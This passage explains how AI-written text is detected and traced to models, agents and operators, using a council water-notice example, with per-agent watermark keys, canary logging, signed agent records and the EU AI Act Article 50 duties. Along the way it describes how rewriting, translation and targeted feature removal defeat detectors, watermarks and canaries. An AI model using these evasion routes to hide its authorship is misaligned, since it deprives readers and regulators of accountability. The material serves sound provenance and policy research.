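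*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that commercial detectors penalise acceptable AI editing and put English learners who use AI to translate at particular risk. The resident who had Claude translate a letter from Polish is in that position. More than 96 per cent of rewrites that the detectors had labelled as AI went undetected by both Pangram and GPTZero after a further rewrite to make them sound human. A council that rejected flagged letters would therefore mostly be rejecting people who hadn't tried to hide anything. It could reasonably ask the writer about a flagged letter, but a flag isn't enough reason to dismiss a complaint.

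### Who wrote the council's paragraph?

The table applies both methods to the paragraph on the council's website. It assumes that the vendor of the summarising agent's model kept the summary and agrees to search for it.

| Question | Stored record | Style detector |
|---|---|---|
| Was AI involved? | Yes, from a strong match | Perhaps, as a probability |
| Which model? | Yes, if the log names it | Often the company, rarely the exact model |
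| Which agent or account? | Yes, if the vendor links outputs to accounts | No |
| Who takes responsibility? | No | No |

A text's style can reveal more about which model wrote it than it used to. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 per cent of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but the more capable Claude Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Both attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, to Claude. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that deliberate rewriting can make style evidence point to the wrong model.

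The drafting agent is harder to identify because it chose the facts but wrote almost none of the final wording. Desai and colleagues also asked models to identify who had supplied a text's ideas, and Claude Fable 5.2 was right about 97 per cent of the time on a small sample. But the models treated precise factual detail as a sign of human ideas, so they might credit a human with the ideas in a summary full of lead readings even if an agent chose every reading. The drafting agent's vendor might find a weak match in its own stored records, but somebody would first have to suspect that an earlier draft existed.

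## Tracing text to one agent among several, and to its principal

Two agents that run on the same vendor's model have much the same style and usually the same watermark. Nian and colleagues try to tell them apart by giving each agent its own secret key. They designed their method, Implicit Execution Tracing, for text that several agents wrote in turns, when the logs and the agents' names are gone and an auditor has only the final text.

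### One key for each agent

As with a green list, the software biases the model's choice of each token. The agent's key and the preceding token set a shuffled order for the whole vocabulary, and a second, fixed key gives each position in that order a small positive or negative value. The software scales each token's value and adds it to the token's score before picking the next token. Over a long passage, the agent uses high-value tokens slightly more often than it would by chance.

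The auditor holds a registry that lists every agent's key and how its model splits text into tokens. To test whether agent a wrote the token at position j, the auditor's software repeats a's shuffle and looks up the token's value, xⱼ(a). A single value means little, so the software averages over a window of w tokens:

f(t, a) = (1/w) · Σ xⱼ(a), summing from j = t to t + w − 1

An agent that did not write the window should score about zero. The software slides the window along the text and records how far the best-matching agent is ahead of the runner-up:

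margin(t) = f(t, best agent) − f(t, runner-up)

It then keeps a running total of how far the margins are above or below their average:

C(t) = Σ (margin(i) − average margin), summing from the segment's start to t

While one agent is writing, the margin stays above average and the total climbs. A window that straddles a handoff contains tokens from both agents, so the agents' scores move closer together and the total falls. The software marks a change where the total is furthest from zero, provided it passes a threshold, and searches the rest of the text in the same way. It then attributes each segment to the agent that matches it best.

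Suppose the drafting agent writes the first 160 tokens of a notice about the town's water, and a second agent adds 96 tokens of health advice. For simplicity, assume the true author's key always averages 0.20 and the other key averages 0. Sliding a 64-token window along the text 16 tokens at a time gives 13 windows, with an average margin of 0.17. The table shows seven of these windows.

| Tokens in window | Drafting agent | Advice agent | Margin | Running total |
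|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 97–160 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 113–176 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 129–192 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| 145–208 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.09 |
| 161–224 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.06 |
| 193–256 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The total peaks at tokens 97 to 160, the last window that the drafting agent wrote alone, so the handoff comes at the end of that window. The advice agent then leads, and the auditor assigns it the rest of the notice.

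Real scores are much noisier. In a test with four agents, a 64-token window put 86 per cent of tokens with the right agent. A 16-token window got 81 per cent right, probably because it has too few tokens to average out random variation. With a 256-token window, which blurs the handoffs, two runs gave 77 and 64 per cent. Since 64 tokens is about 48 words, the method should suit agents that each contribute a paragraph or more, but it could easily miss a single inserted sentence.

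### Tests with four to six agents

Nian and colleagues ran their main tests on agents built on a small Llama model, with 484 samples in each of nine settings. They arranged the agents in a star, where a central agent exchanges messages with all the others; a chain, where each agent passes its work to the next; or a tree, where the work spreads down branches.

The table gives two scores as percentages. Token accuracy is the share of tokens that the auditor assigned to the right agent. The overlap score also penalises the auditor for assigning too much text to an agent. For each agent, it divides the number of correctly assigned tokens by the number that the agent wrote or the auditor assigned to it, then averages the results across agents.

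| Agents | Star: accuracy / overlap | Chain: accuracy / overlap | Tree: accuracy / overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86.6 / 81.4 | 86.3 / 83.0 | 86.7 / 83.4 |
| 5 | 84.6 / 84.3 | 85.1 / 83.9 | 83.2 / 83.1 |
| 6 | 83.0 / 81.9 | 82.9 / 84.0 | 81.8 / 83.5 |

In two of the six-agent settings, the overlap score is higher than the accuracy. This is odd because it cannot happen when all the agents write equal amounts.

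Much of the benefit seems to come from having separate keys. When Nian and colleagues gave each agent its own green-list key, accuracy was between 79 and 83 per cent, only two to seven points lower than with their own method. A language model sorting the text by author without any keys got at most 32 per cent right. Their method has a larger advantage in recovering the order in which agents' passages follow one another, though that order need not match which agents sent messages to which.

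A second dataset, Who&When, contains records of failed jobs with notes on which agent caused each failure. Nian and colleagues removed the agents' names and asked a model to identify the agent responsible. Its success rate fell from 35–54 per cent, depending on the search procedure, to 0–4 per cent. This drop was almost inevitable because the records no longer contained any names. After the auditor restored the names from the keys, the rate rose to 22–24 per cent, about half the rate with the original records.

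They also joined all the messages together and cut them again at random points. Tracing helped here too, raising one procedure's success rate from 25 to 37 per cent. Replacing personal details such as names and email addresses with placeholders made almost no difference, except for a small drop in two of the six-agent settings.

Rewriting did more damage. Translating the text into French and back lowered token accuracy by 2.4 points, and going through Chinese lowered it by 5.3. Replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text lowered it by 5.6. For these tests, Nian and colleagues gave the auditor the true boundaries between segments, so it only had to choose among four known agents for each one. This may partly explain why the losses look mild next to what translation did to other watermarks.

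### What the auditor needs, and what a last agent can erase

Implicit Execution Tracing requires every agent to use its key honestly and everyone to trust the auditor. Nian and colleagues did not test deliberate removal or forgery. The registry needs protection because anyone who obtains an agent's key can write text that appears to come from that agent.

The software that picks the tokens must also apply the key. Customers of a hosted model normally can't change that software, so the council's suppliers would need their vendor to set up a key for each agent.

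The formulas always select one of the registered agents, even if none of them wrote the text. If the employee rewrote two sentences, the auditor would attribute those sentences to one of the agents unless the software also required a minimum score.

Nian and colleagues did not test what happens when the last agent rewrites everything, but the result is fairly predictable from the formulas. The last agent chooses every token, so its key matches throughout, and the auditor finds one segment with one author. In the water-quality chain, the auditor would correctly identify the summarising agent as the writer of the paragraph but find almost no trace of the drafting agent. This is a serious weakness, because a group of agents often includes one that combines the others' work into a single answer.

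### From the agent to the account

Even if the auditor names the right agent, the resident may not know who runs it. Chocron and colleagues argue that an output watermark can't identify the operator, because it shows at best which model wrote a text, and thousands of accounts may use that model. That is true of the watermarks in common use. A multi-bit watermark could carry an account number, but every customer's text would then contain a traceable identifier.

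In Chocron and colleagues' method, an authorised body instead places distinctive content, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The agent's software passes the content to the model, and the vendor's log records it next to the account.

If an unknown agent keeps turning the council's monthly sampling results into briefings with the wrong figure for lead, the authorised body could add a made-up reference code to the next set of results. It could note when the agent fetched them, then ask the vendors to search their logs for the code within a few minutes of that time. The vendor that finds it can warn or suspend the account holder, or pass on their name if the law requires it.

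The code has to reach the model intact, but software that cleans up or summarises web pages may drop it. In the tests, a simple text search found every code that got through. An operator who wants to avoid discovery can rewrite everything before it reaches the model. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues replace the code with a secret combination of ordinary features. In a phone call, these might be the caller's mood, the topic and a habit of speech.

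They tested combinations of five features on synthetic chats, web pages and an agent that attacked practice websites. The vendor's classifier, which looked for at least three or four of the five, found about 96 or 97 per cent of the marked sessions. Simple rephrasing reduced detection only slightly for web pages, but to 83 per cent for chats. When the operator knew the whole list of possible features and rewrote any that appeared, detection in chats fell to 19 per cent.

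False matches are a bigger concern for people who have done nothing wrong. The classifier matched 1.5 per cent of unmarked chats and 10.6 per cent of unmarked web pages. If 1,000 unrelated sessions were active at the time, it would falsely match about 15 at the chat rate or 106 at the web page rate. The vendor therefore gets a shortlist that somebody has to check.

This method traces an agent that is still running, but the resident has only a finished paragraph. If somebody found the original briefing, a long passage from it could still serve as the code. The summarising agent's vendor could search its logs for that passage and find the account that submitted it. The method can't trace an operator that runs a model on its own computers, because no vendor logs its requests.

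### Agents that identify themselves

This tracing would be unnecessary if agents identified themselves, but most don't. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 products in their index had no documented practice of disclosing AI use by default. Only seven published stable identifiers that a website could check, and six imitated a person's browser.

In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) propose a standard way for agents to identify themselves to websites. The proposal, known as Web Bot Auth, is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The agent's software signs part of each request with a private key and gives the web address of the matching public key. The website fetches that key to check the signature, and can recognise the address next time.

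The signature doesn't establish who operates the agent or whether anyone authorised the request. By default, it doesn't cover the text in the request either. If the drafting agent posted its briefing to a website this way, somebody could change the words without invalidating the signature, unless the agent had also signed a hash of them. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an agent's verified identity, so a valid signature doesn't show that a language model took part.

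Companies have begun to use the system anyway. According to the security vendor CHEQ, OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT's agent, Shopify announced in May 2026 that it signs requests from its bots and agents, and Google started signing requests from its crawlers in June.

### Proving whom an agent acts for

An identifier for the agent does not show who its principal is. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) sets a higher standard, under which outsiders can verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, which person it acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do.

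*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do much of this with OAuth, the system behind many "allow this app to access your account" screens. Suppose the council wants the drafting agent to read its database of water samples. A council officer signs in and approves the request, and the authorisation server gives the agent an access token, a digital pass with one field that identifies the agent and another that identifies the officer. The database checks both fields, and a log records them with the action and the time. An IETF working group has adopted the draft and continues the work under a new name.

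The database could then identify whom the agent represents, but the resident could not, because the pass accompanies the request for data and not the briefing the agent writes afterwards. The officer's approval also covers only access to the samples, so it does not show that anyone at the council approved what the agent wrote about them.

Tracing gets harder as the chain of agents grows. If the drafting agent delegates analysis of the samples to a second agent, the second should receive no more authority than the first, and every service should be able to trace that authority back to the council. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, found no production-ready standard for doing this across several agents. They cite survey results in which only 22 per cent of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 46 per cent let them use shared keys. If two agents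 share a key, someone reading a log can't tell them apart by the key alone. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes newer research systems that attach signed limits to each delegated task.

Methods for tracing an agent's action to its principal are more developed for payments than for text. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol in which the user's signed permission contains a hash of the transaction, so a shop can check that the user approved that particular purchase. A council officer could sign the hash of a finished water notice in the same way. But unlike a purchase, a notice is likely to change after approval, and an edited notice would no longer match the signed hash.

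### Signed message histories

A record of an agent's whole session can show what is lost when the last agent rewrites the text. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for such records. The format stores the messages, the tools the agent used and the results. It also links entries and has a field for whether each contributor was a person, an AI system or both. A digital signature reveals later changes to the record.

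With this record, an auditor could see the 600-token briefing arrive and the 150-token summary leave, even if the two shared no sentences. If the drafting agent's operator kept a similar record, the auditor could follow the chain back another step. The council would need both companies to cooperate, and someone would still have to connect the edited web page to the summary.

The signature can't show that the record was complete when it was signed. An operator could leave out an embarrassing message before signing, so Birkholz and colleagues also want evidence of how the software made the recording. Their February draft was due to expire in August 2026. According to slides for an IETF meeting, no IETF standard exists for signed records that work across vendors.

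Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping the records for at least 12 months, which would have been long enough in the West Midlands Police case. But keeping them longer also gives private details more time to leak. A related IETF proposal would let someone remove an entry with personal information and keep the rest. This helps with privacy, provided that person can't also use it to hide a mistake.

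### Accountability and anonymous speech

Suppose an employee of the town's water company discovers that somebody has falsified the lead readings and uses an agent to write to a newspaper. A notice that AI helped with the letter would do the employee little harm, but being identifiable through the agent could get them fired. Residents rely on the advice on the council's website, however, so they have good reason to know whose agent wrote it.

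Some proposals let an agent identify itself without naming the person it represents. Bandara and colleagues suggest that agents send websites a field for that person, which can be set to "anonymous". Meunier and Major advise against tying a public key to an individual, and they stress that an unsigned request is not evidence that the sender has something to hide. That principle will be hard to maintain if more websites give signed agents better access, as CHEQ reports Shopify already does.

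An agent can also prove a fact about its principal without naming it. Otsuka and colleagues describe cryptographic proofs that show someone holds a valid credential and reveal nothing else about them. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), an agent discloses only selected identifiers in each setting. A newspaper might accept proof that a letter came from an employee of the water company, but a resident reading a water notice would learn too little from proof that it came from "a registered organisation".

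Owner tracing avoids public disclosure, since the vendor searches its logs only after an authorised request. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to authenticate and record these requests, and to review any match before acting on it. But the canary identifies an agent by what it has read, so the water company could plant a code in an internal memo and, if it persuaded an authorised body to help, find the employee whose agent had read it. Chocron and colleagues include police forces, platform abuse teams and infrastructure providers among the bodies that might make requests. When a search could expose a source or a critic, requiring a court order would be safer than relying on the vendor's own review.

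Tracing can also stop at an account that doesn't lead to a person, as it did with the seven invented journalists.

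## The EU duty to mark AI output

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-made. A provider that watermarks its text but offers no way to check for the watermark does not comply. The duty covers only whether an AI system generated or altered the content, and EU law doesn't require anybody to trace AI text to an account or a person.

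The provider's methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The European Commission explained these terms in guidelines it approved on 20 July 2026. An effective method lets people distinguish the system's output from other content, and a reliable one does so accurately for every kind of content the system produces. A robust method still works after common changes and deliberate attacks. Interoperable methods work across different companies' systems. Feasibility depends on the technology available now, not on one company's resources, though costs and the limits of each type of content also matter. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

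The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment gave providers until 2 December to make systems that were already on the market comply, so the transition period has just ended. Providers don't have to mark output from before August.

An authority can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million can be fined at most €60,000, and a company with a turnover of €10 billion can be fined up to €300 million.

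### Which texts need a mark

The duty falls on the provider of the finished system, not on the company behind the model. If a start-up sells the drafting agent under its own name, the start-up must make sure the agent's output is marked, even if the agent runs on another company's model. The start-up can rely on the model company's watermark but remains responsible for compliance. If the model company is OpenAI, a start-up with EU customers would need to turn on the API's optional watermark or mark the output another way.

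The duty also covers open-source systems, and systems from outside the EU if people use their output in the EU. A council that builds its own chatbot and runs it under its own name becomes a provider too.

Agents produce a lot of text that nobody reads, and the European Commission exempts most of it from the marking duty. Providers don't have to mark an agent's intermediate reasoning, its requests to websites, or messages between agents that no person sees. Source code and its comments are also exempt, and very short outputs such as single words and image captions are too.

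Internal business output is also exempt, but only if it meets three conditions. It must be strictly technical, such as engineering designs or internal documentation. It must be meant only for a limited, predefined group of professionals inside the provider's and deployer's organisations. It must not be meant for anyone outside, and the company must have safeguards, such as access controls, to keep it from getting out. A summary that any employee can paste into an email would probably fail the last condition.

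If a system works on existing text, the duty depends on how much the system changes it. Correcting grammar and spelling, polishing the style slightly and transcribing a conversation count as minor changes that need no mark. The Commission also counts translation as a minor change. Providers must mark summaries, and also paraphrases that change a text's style, structure and meaning. Text that mixes human and AI writing needs a mark too if the AI's part goes beyond minor changes.

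Providers do not have to keep a full provenance chain. A mark on the council's paragraph would show that an AI system had produced it, but the law requires no record of the briefing or the drafting agent. The Commission also advises against processing information about a text's creator in order to mark the text. This protects the privacy of people who use AI, but it means the resident can answer only the first of the four questions about who wrote the paragraph.

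### What signatories of the code promise

The Act doesn't prescribe a technology. Section 1 of the code of practice, published in June 2026, fills in the details for providers. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission says the code adds no duties beyond those in the Act. Providers that don't sign must prove their compliance another way and can expect more requests for information. Signing doesn't conclusively prove compliance, but authorities may reduce a provider's fine for following the code.

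The European Commission's code distinguishes two kinds of text. Containerised text is inside a structured file, such as a PDF, Word document or HTML file. Free-form text is a bare sequence of characters, such as the words in a chat window. Containerised text needs two layers of marking, signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because no single technique yet meets all four requirements. Free-form text needs only the watermark, on the grounds that it can't carry metadata. C2PA's method can hide a manifest in invisible characters, so this isn't strictly true, but such a manifest breaks so easily that not requiring one seems reasonable.

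The code doesn't name a metadata standard. IPTC concludes that C2PA is the only technology that fits the description.

Signatories don't have to watermark "very short text", which for now means fewer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. The drafters expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. They accept that watermarks in free-form text just above the threshold may be less reliable than in very long texts.

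The drafters suggest optional logging, particularly for text, but a provider can't rely on logging or fingerprints alone. If it keeps a log, it may record only the output and must delete the log once it has served its purpose.

Signatories must also make "best efforts" to keep the metadata in files that users give their systems. If the summarising agent receives the briefing as a signed PDF and produces a Word document, it should preserve the PDF's metadata where technically feasible. If it produces free-form text, it has nowhere to put the metadata. The commitment doesn't cover watermarks, so an agent may destroy a text's watermark by summarising it without breaching the commitment.

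The code includes paraphrasing and "translation cycles" among the ordinary changes that marks should withstand, but sets no minimum detection rate. Signatories test their own systems until recognised benchmarks exist. OpenAI's detector misses most short passages after light editing, but that is not automatically a failure under the code, because the Act requires robustness only as far as technically feasible.

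### Who can check for a mark

Under the code, signatories must offer a free detection tool. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if the tool is expensive to run, but they may never charge regulators, police, journalists, researchers or civil society groups. The result must show, as far as feasible, whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or something else. Users can also download a signed copy of the result with a hash of the text they checked, which could help a journalist prove later what the tool reported.

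The European Commission's code allows a provider to limit its watermark detector for free-form text to verified experts with a legitimate need, on the grounds that results could be misleading. This restriction is supposed to end when better methods become standard. Until then, a resident could check the briefing's PDF for signed metadata but might be unable to check the paragraph on the council's website for a watermark.

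In *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, Ball (2026) calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" and argues that a provider can comply fully while a person who receives a marked image from a friend learns nothing from the mark. The Act also contains separate duties to tell people directly, so it doesn't rely on machine-readable marks alone. For free-form text, though, the objection is strong. The Commission's own guidelines require providers to make detection available to people who may be exposed to the content, and a resident reading a council website is one of them.

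Opening the detectors to everyone would create a different problem. As ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* points out, someone wrongly accused of using AI could not get an independent second result, because only the provider can run the test. Restricting access for now is defensible, but the public then has to rely on experts to request tests on its behalf.

Experts have difficulties too, because they must currently ask each provider in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, and the code gives them several options:

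- a standard connection that sends a query to the right provider's detector
- a "signpost", a publicly readable mark in the content that shows which detector to use
- a shared detection service run by a group of signatories

For text, the connection or the shared service looks more practical than a signpost. In free-form text, a signpost would have to fit into the same words as the watermark and could weaken it, and the code forbids solutions that weaken other watermarks.

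### Who has signed, and what they have done for text

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed Section 1, according to the European Commission's list. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Barcelona Provincial Council has signed this section and the one for deployers, which shows that a public body can have both sets of duties. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, are not on the list, but they still have to comply with the Act when they offer AI systems in the EU.

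Anthropic announced a text watermark on 2 August, the day the duty took effect. Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Ghost in the Text* describes the watermark as a response to the law, not a breakthrough in detection. Information Age reports that Google was already watermarking most of its AI-generated text.

On 2 September, Anthropic opened a free checker that anyone can use without logging in. Switas notes that it checks files for Content Credentials but does not check text. So although Anthropic marks all its text, it has not yet given the general public a tool to check text for those marks.

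OpenAI waited until October, and it describes its narrower rollout as a phased approach. It says opinions on the benefits and responsible uses of text watermarks are still developing. It had already released public tools that recognise images and audio from its models.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts reject some critics' claim that watermarks make AI writing worse by pushing a model away from the most precise word. Google DeepMind's test with Gemini users also counts against the claim, although thumbs-up ratings are a crude measure of whether a legal clause uses exactly the right word.

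### The water briefing under the rules

The table shows the briefing's path to the news site, assuming the town is in the EU and the providers of all three AI systems have signed the code.

| Text | Does Article 50(2) require a mark? | What the code requires |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting agent's reasoning | No | Nothing |
| Briefing that only the summarising agent reads | No | Nothing |
| Briefing as a PDF for council staff | Yes | Signed metadata and a watermark |
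| 150-token summary in a chat window | Yes, if feasible | Nothing, because it is too short |
| The same summary in a Word document | Yes | Signed metadata |
| Employee's edits | No, because a person made them | Nothing |
| News site's translation | No | No new mark |

In the worst case, the text is never marked, even though all three providers follow the rules. The drafting agent sends its briefing straight to the summarising agent, which puts a summary in a chat window. The employee edits the summary, the colleague posts it, and the news site translates it.

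The exemption for messages between agents depends on whether a person will see them, which the provider may not know. If a council officer later opens the briefing to check the figure for lead, the exemption no longer clearly applies. A cautious provider would mark everything its agent writes. This takes little extra work if the model's software already adds a watermark, and it would also help an investigator who later recovers the briefing.

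The exemption still makes sense for most of the hundreds of messages an agent may exchange about a single job, because people can't be deceived by messages they never see. But the summarising agent passes the drafting agent's claims on to people, and no rule requires it to reveal that another agent supplied them.

### Text under 200 tokens

The guidelines and the code seem to conflict over the council's summary. The guidelines list summaries among the texts that need a mark, and a 150-token paragraph is much longer than the captions and single words they exempt. Yet under the code, signatories don't have to watermark it. The two are compatible only because the Act requires no more than what is technically feasible, and the drafters judged that shorter text often can't carry a watermark with even basic reliability.

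The best argument for the threshold is that false results can do harm. If a detector can't reliably tell marked from unmarked text at 150 tokens, a provider must either miss many AI texts or wrongly flag more human ones. A council that used such a detector on residents' complaints would learn little from it and might ignore a genuine complaint. The guidelines also allow providers to weigh the cost of a mark against its benefit.

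However, the 150-word threshold excludes many emails and most social media posts. Large manipulation campaigns, which the transparency duties are meant to make harder, also often use short texts. Most social media comments like those from the operators behind the invented journalists would fall below the threshold.

In practice, the gap is probably smaller than the code suggests. Watermarks like Google's and Anthropic's work on each token as the model writes it, before the length of the text is known. If the summarising agent runs on Claude, its summary probably has a watermark whether or not the code requires one. The threshold just means the provider doesn't have to prove its detector works on such a short text.

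The file format matters more. If the employee receives the same 150 tokens in a Word document, the summarising agent's provider must sign the file, because the length limit applies only to watermarks. The council could therefore close part of the gap by having the agent deliver its summaries as documents and keeping the originals, but text copied into an email would not carry the signature.

### Translations

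The news site's translation raises a different issue. It could carry a mark, as Claude's watermarked translations show, but the rules don't require one. The European Commission exempts translation because it treats it as a minor alteration that leaves the text's meaning, style and intent intact.

This makes sense if a person wrote the original, like the resident who has Claude translate a complaint from Polish. A faithful translation doesn't mislead readers about whose ideas it contains. Requiring marks on all translations would also impose costs on many services and fill the web with marks on human work, which would make the marks less informative.

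The same reasoning fails when an AI system wrote the original, because the translation then hides evidence of AI authorship that the source text would have revealed. Suppose the council publishes the full 600-token briefing with its watermark intact, and the news site translates it. The watermark is lost, and the exemption means that nothing has to replace it. The drafting agent's provider is supposed to make its watermark robust, but the code mentions only translation cycles, in which a text returns to its original language. Even those erase most text watermarks.

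Metadata offers some protection. If the news site gives the translation system a digitally signed PDF, a provider that has signed the code should try to preserve the marks in the translated file. This arguably applies even though the translation needs no mark of its own, because the code's commitment covers marks already on the input. But if the site's editor copies the text from the council's web page, there is no metadata to preserve.

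A narrower exemption could cover only translations of unmarked text. The translation system would check its input for known marks and add its own mark if it found one, so the translated briefing would be marked but the Polish complaint would not. At present, checking would be slow and unreliable, because the system would have to query every provider's detector and any false alarm would cause it to mark a translation wrongly. Checking would also reveal the text to several companies, which rules it out for confidential documents unless the checks can run locally.

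The detectors that signatories must connect by February 2027 would make such a rule more practical, at least for public web pages. The AI Office must review the code at least every two years and could lower the 200-token threshold then. The translation exemption is in the guidelines, which the Commission can revise whenever it sees a need.

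## The EU duties to tell people: agents in conversation and published text

The machine-readable marks that Article 50(2) requires help only people who have a tool to read them. Two other parts of Article 50 require a notice that anyone can see or hear. Article 50(1) places this duty on providers of AI systems that deal with people directly, and Article 50(4) places it on deployers for AI text that informs the public.

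### When an agent contacts someone

Under Article 50(1), if an AI system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The European Commission defines interaction broadly in its guidelines. A single question and answer is enough, and the AI system can start the exchange, so an agent that emails residents to ask about their tap water would need to disclose that it is AI. The duty doesn't cover spam filters or automatic translation tools, because they don't hold a conversation.

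The Commission expects more from agents than from chatbots because agents can make bookings, buy things and negotiate contracts for people. An agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. If the drafting agent emails a laboratory about a missing lead reading, the laboratory's staff should be able to see that an AI system wrote the email on the council's behalf.

The second half of that rule has a weaker legal basis than the first. Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The part about the principal comes from the guidelines, which are not binding, so a provider could challenge their reading of the Article in court.

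Providers often can't predict whom an agent will meet. When they can't, the Commission wants them to build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instructions, so that the agent identifies itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. This also applies to agents working in a group, if one of them deals with a person.

Agents should also identify themselves to the person instructing them, at every new interaction and at key steps such as asking for authorisation or reporting results. The Commission counts relying on another AI system's output as one of these steps, so the employee should get a notice when the summarising agent uses the drafting agent's briefing. Under the guidelines, the agent should disclose itself at that point, but it isn't clearly required to mention the other system. A provider could argue that "This summary is by an AI system" is enough, although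 adding "and draws on a briefing by another AI system" would tell the employee something new.

### What counts as a notice

One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. It could be a label at the top of an agent's email or a spoken sentence at the start of a call. Agents can also present credentials that others can verify, and the Commission suggests storing proof of an agent's identity and authority in the EU's Digital Identity Wallets.

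A line in the terms and conditions is not enough on its own, and neither is a watermark the person can't perceive. The Commission also rejects vague words such as "assistant" and general banners such as "Services on this website use AI". It expects reminders in riskier settings, including health advice and complaints handling. A system must also disclose what it is when somebody asks or seems confused.

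Article 50(1) has two exceptions. One covers some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. The other applies when it is obvious that the person is dealing with AI, and the Commission limits this exception to cases where there is almost no doubt. A public helpdesk chatbot needs a notice, even though most people know that such chatbots exist, but an internal assistant doesn't need one if its users are trained staff who know they are using AI.

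This second exception could well cover the council's summarising agent, in which case the employee might get no notice. It is obvious to the employee that the summariser is an AI system, but not that an AI system also wrote the briefing.

Neither exception protects anonymity. If a whistleblower at the water company has an agent write directly to a newspaper, then on the Commission's reading the agent should disclose whom it represents. Article 50(1) doesn't apply if the whistleblower instead copies the agent's letter and sends it personally.

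### When a person sends the message

The duty covers only direct interaction, which ends when a person passes on the AI system's output. Customer service staff can therefore use AI to help them write replies without telling the customer. To stop companies from exploiting this, the Commission adds that the mere possibility of human review doesn't remove the duty. A service that mixes AI and human replies must disclose the AI ones, unless people have properly reviewed and sent them "as the main interlocutors".

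Suppose a resident emails the council about brown tap water. If an agent replies from the council's mailbox, and an officer could look at the reply but doesn't, the resident must get a notice about the AI. No notice is required if the officer reads the agent's draft, corrects it and sends it under her own name.

The rules are less clear for an officer who approves 200 drafts in a seven-hour day, or about one every two minutes. The guidelines explain what proper review means for published text but not for conversation. Two minutes may be plenty to review a message confirming an appointment, but probably not advice on whether the water is safe to drink.

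There are good reasons to end the duty here. An officer who has read and sent a letter can answer questions about it, and if notices appeared on all correspondence that staff drafted with AI help, readers would soon ignore them. But this is also where AI authorship disappears from view in the water-quality chain.

### Which published texts need a label

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. It also requires labels on deepfakes, which are realistic but false AI images, audio or video.

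A text counts as published if a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they have to pay. The Commission excludes professional correspondence, internal company networks and small closed chat groups. To count as informing the public, a text must communicate knowledge, opinions or facts.

Public interest covers politics, public services, health, the environment, consumer safety and any other development that people might reasonably debate, including local matters. The Commission's examples include an AI summary on a newspaper's website of an article about a town council's decision, and a weather institute's AI-generated storm warning on social media.

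The duty does not cover fantasy novels or a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user. It covers advertisements and product descriptions only when they make claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability.

The European Commission's code of practice requires disclosure even for single words and brief phrases, though a notice next to the text or at the start of a session is enough. The council's 150-token paragraph is too short to need a watermark under the code, but it can still need a visible label.

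A text also needs a label if AI generated it before the duty took effect in August but the deployer published it afterwards. Age alone therefore doesn't exempt old AI drafts held by councils and companies.

### The exception for reviewed text

Deployers don't have to label a text if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

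Human review requires people with relevant knowledge to deliberately examine the substance of the text, and the Commission treats fact-checking as the minimum. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or similar body can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that power. Correcting spelling doesn't qualify, and neither does an editorial policy that nobody applies to the text.

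The responsible person or organisation must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The publisher should make that party's identity and contact details easy to find, but they can appear in a website's terms and conditions. The terms are much less visible than the top of an article, where the AI label would have been.

The table applies these tests to the council's paragraph. It assumes that the council accepts editorial responsibility and publishes its contact details.

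| What happens before publication | Does the paragraph need a label? |
|---|---|
| An officer corrects the spelling | Yes |
| A second AI system checks the facts and an officer corrects the grammar | Yes |
| The council's chemist checks the facts and figures against the sampling results | No |
| The chemist checks it, and an AI system then rewrites it in simpler language | Yes |
| The chemist checks it, and an AI system then corrects a comma | Probably not |

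The last two rows differ because only a substantive AI change after sign-off cancels the exception. An organisation that runs AI tools in its publishing system can therefore lose the exception without noticing. If the system automatically shortens the chemist's approved text to fit the page, somebody has to review the shorter version. The rule is sensible because shortening "no lead above the legal limit" to "no lead" would introduce an error after the last human check.

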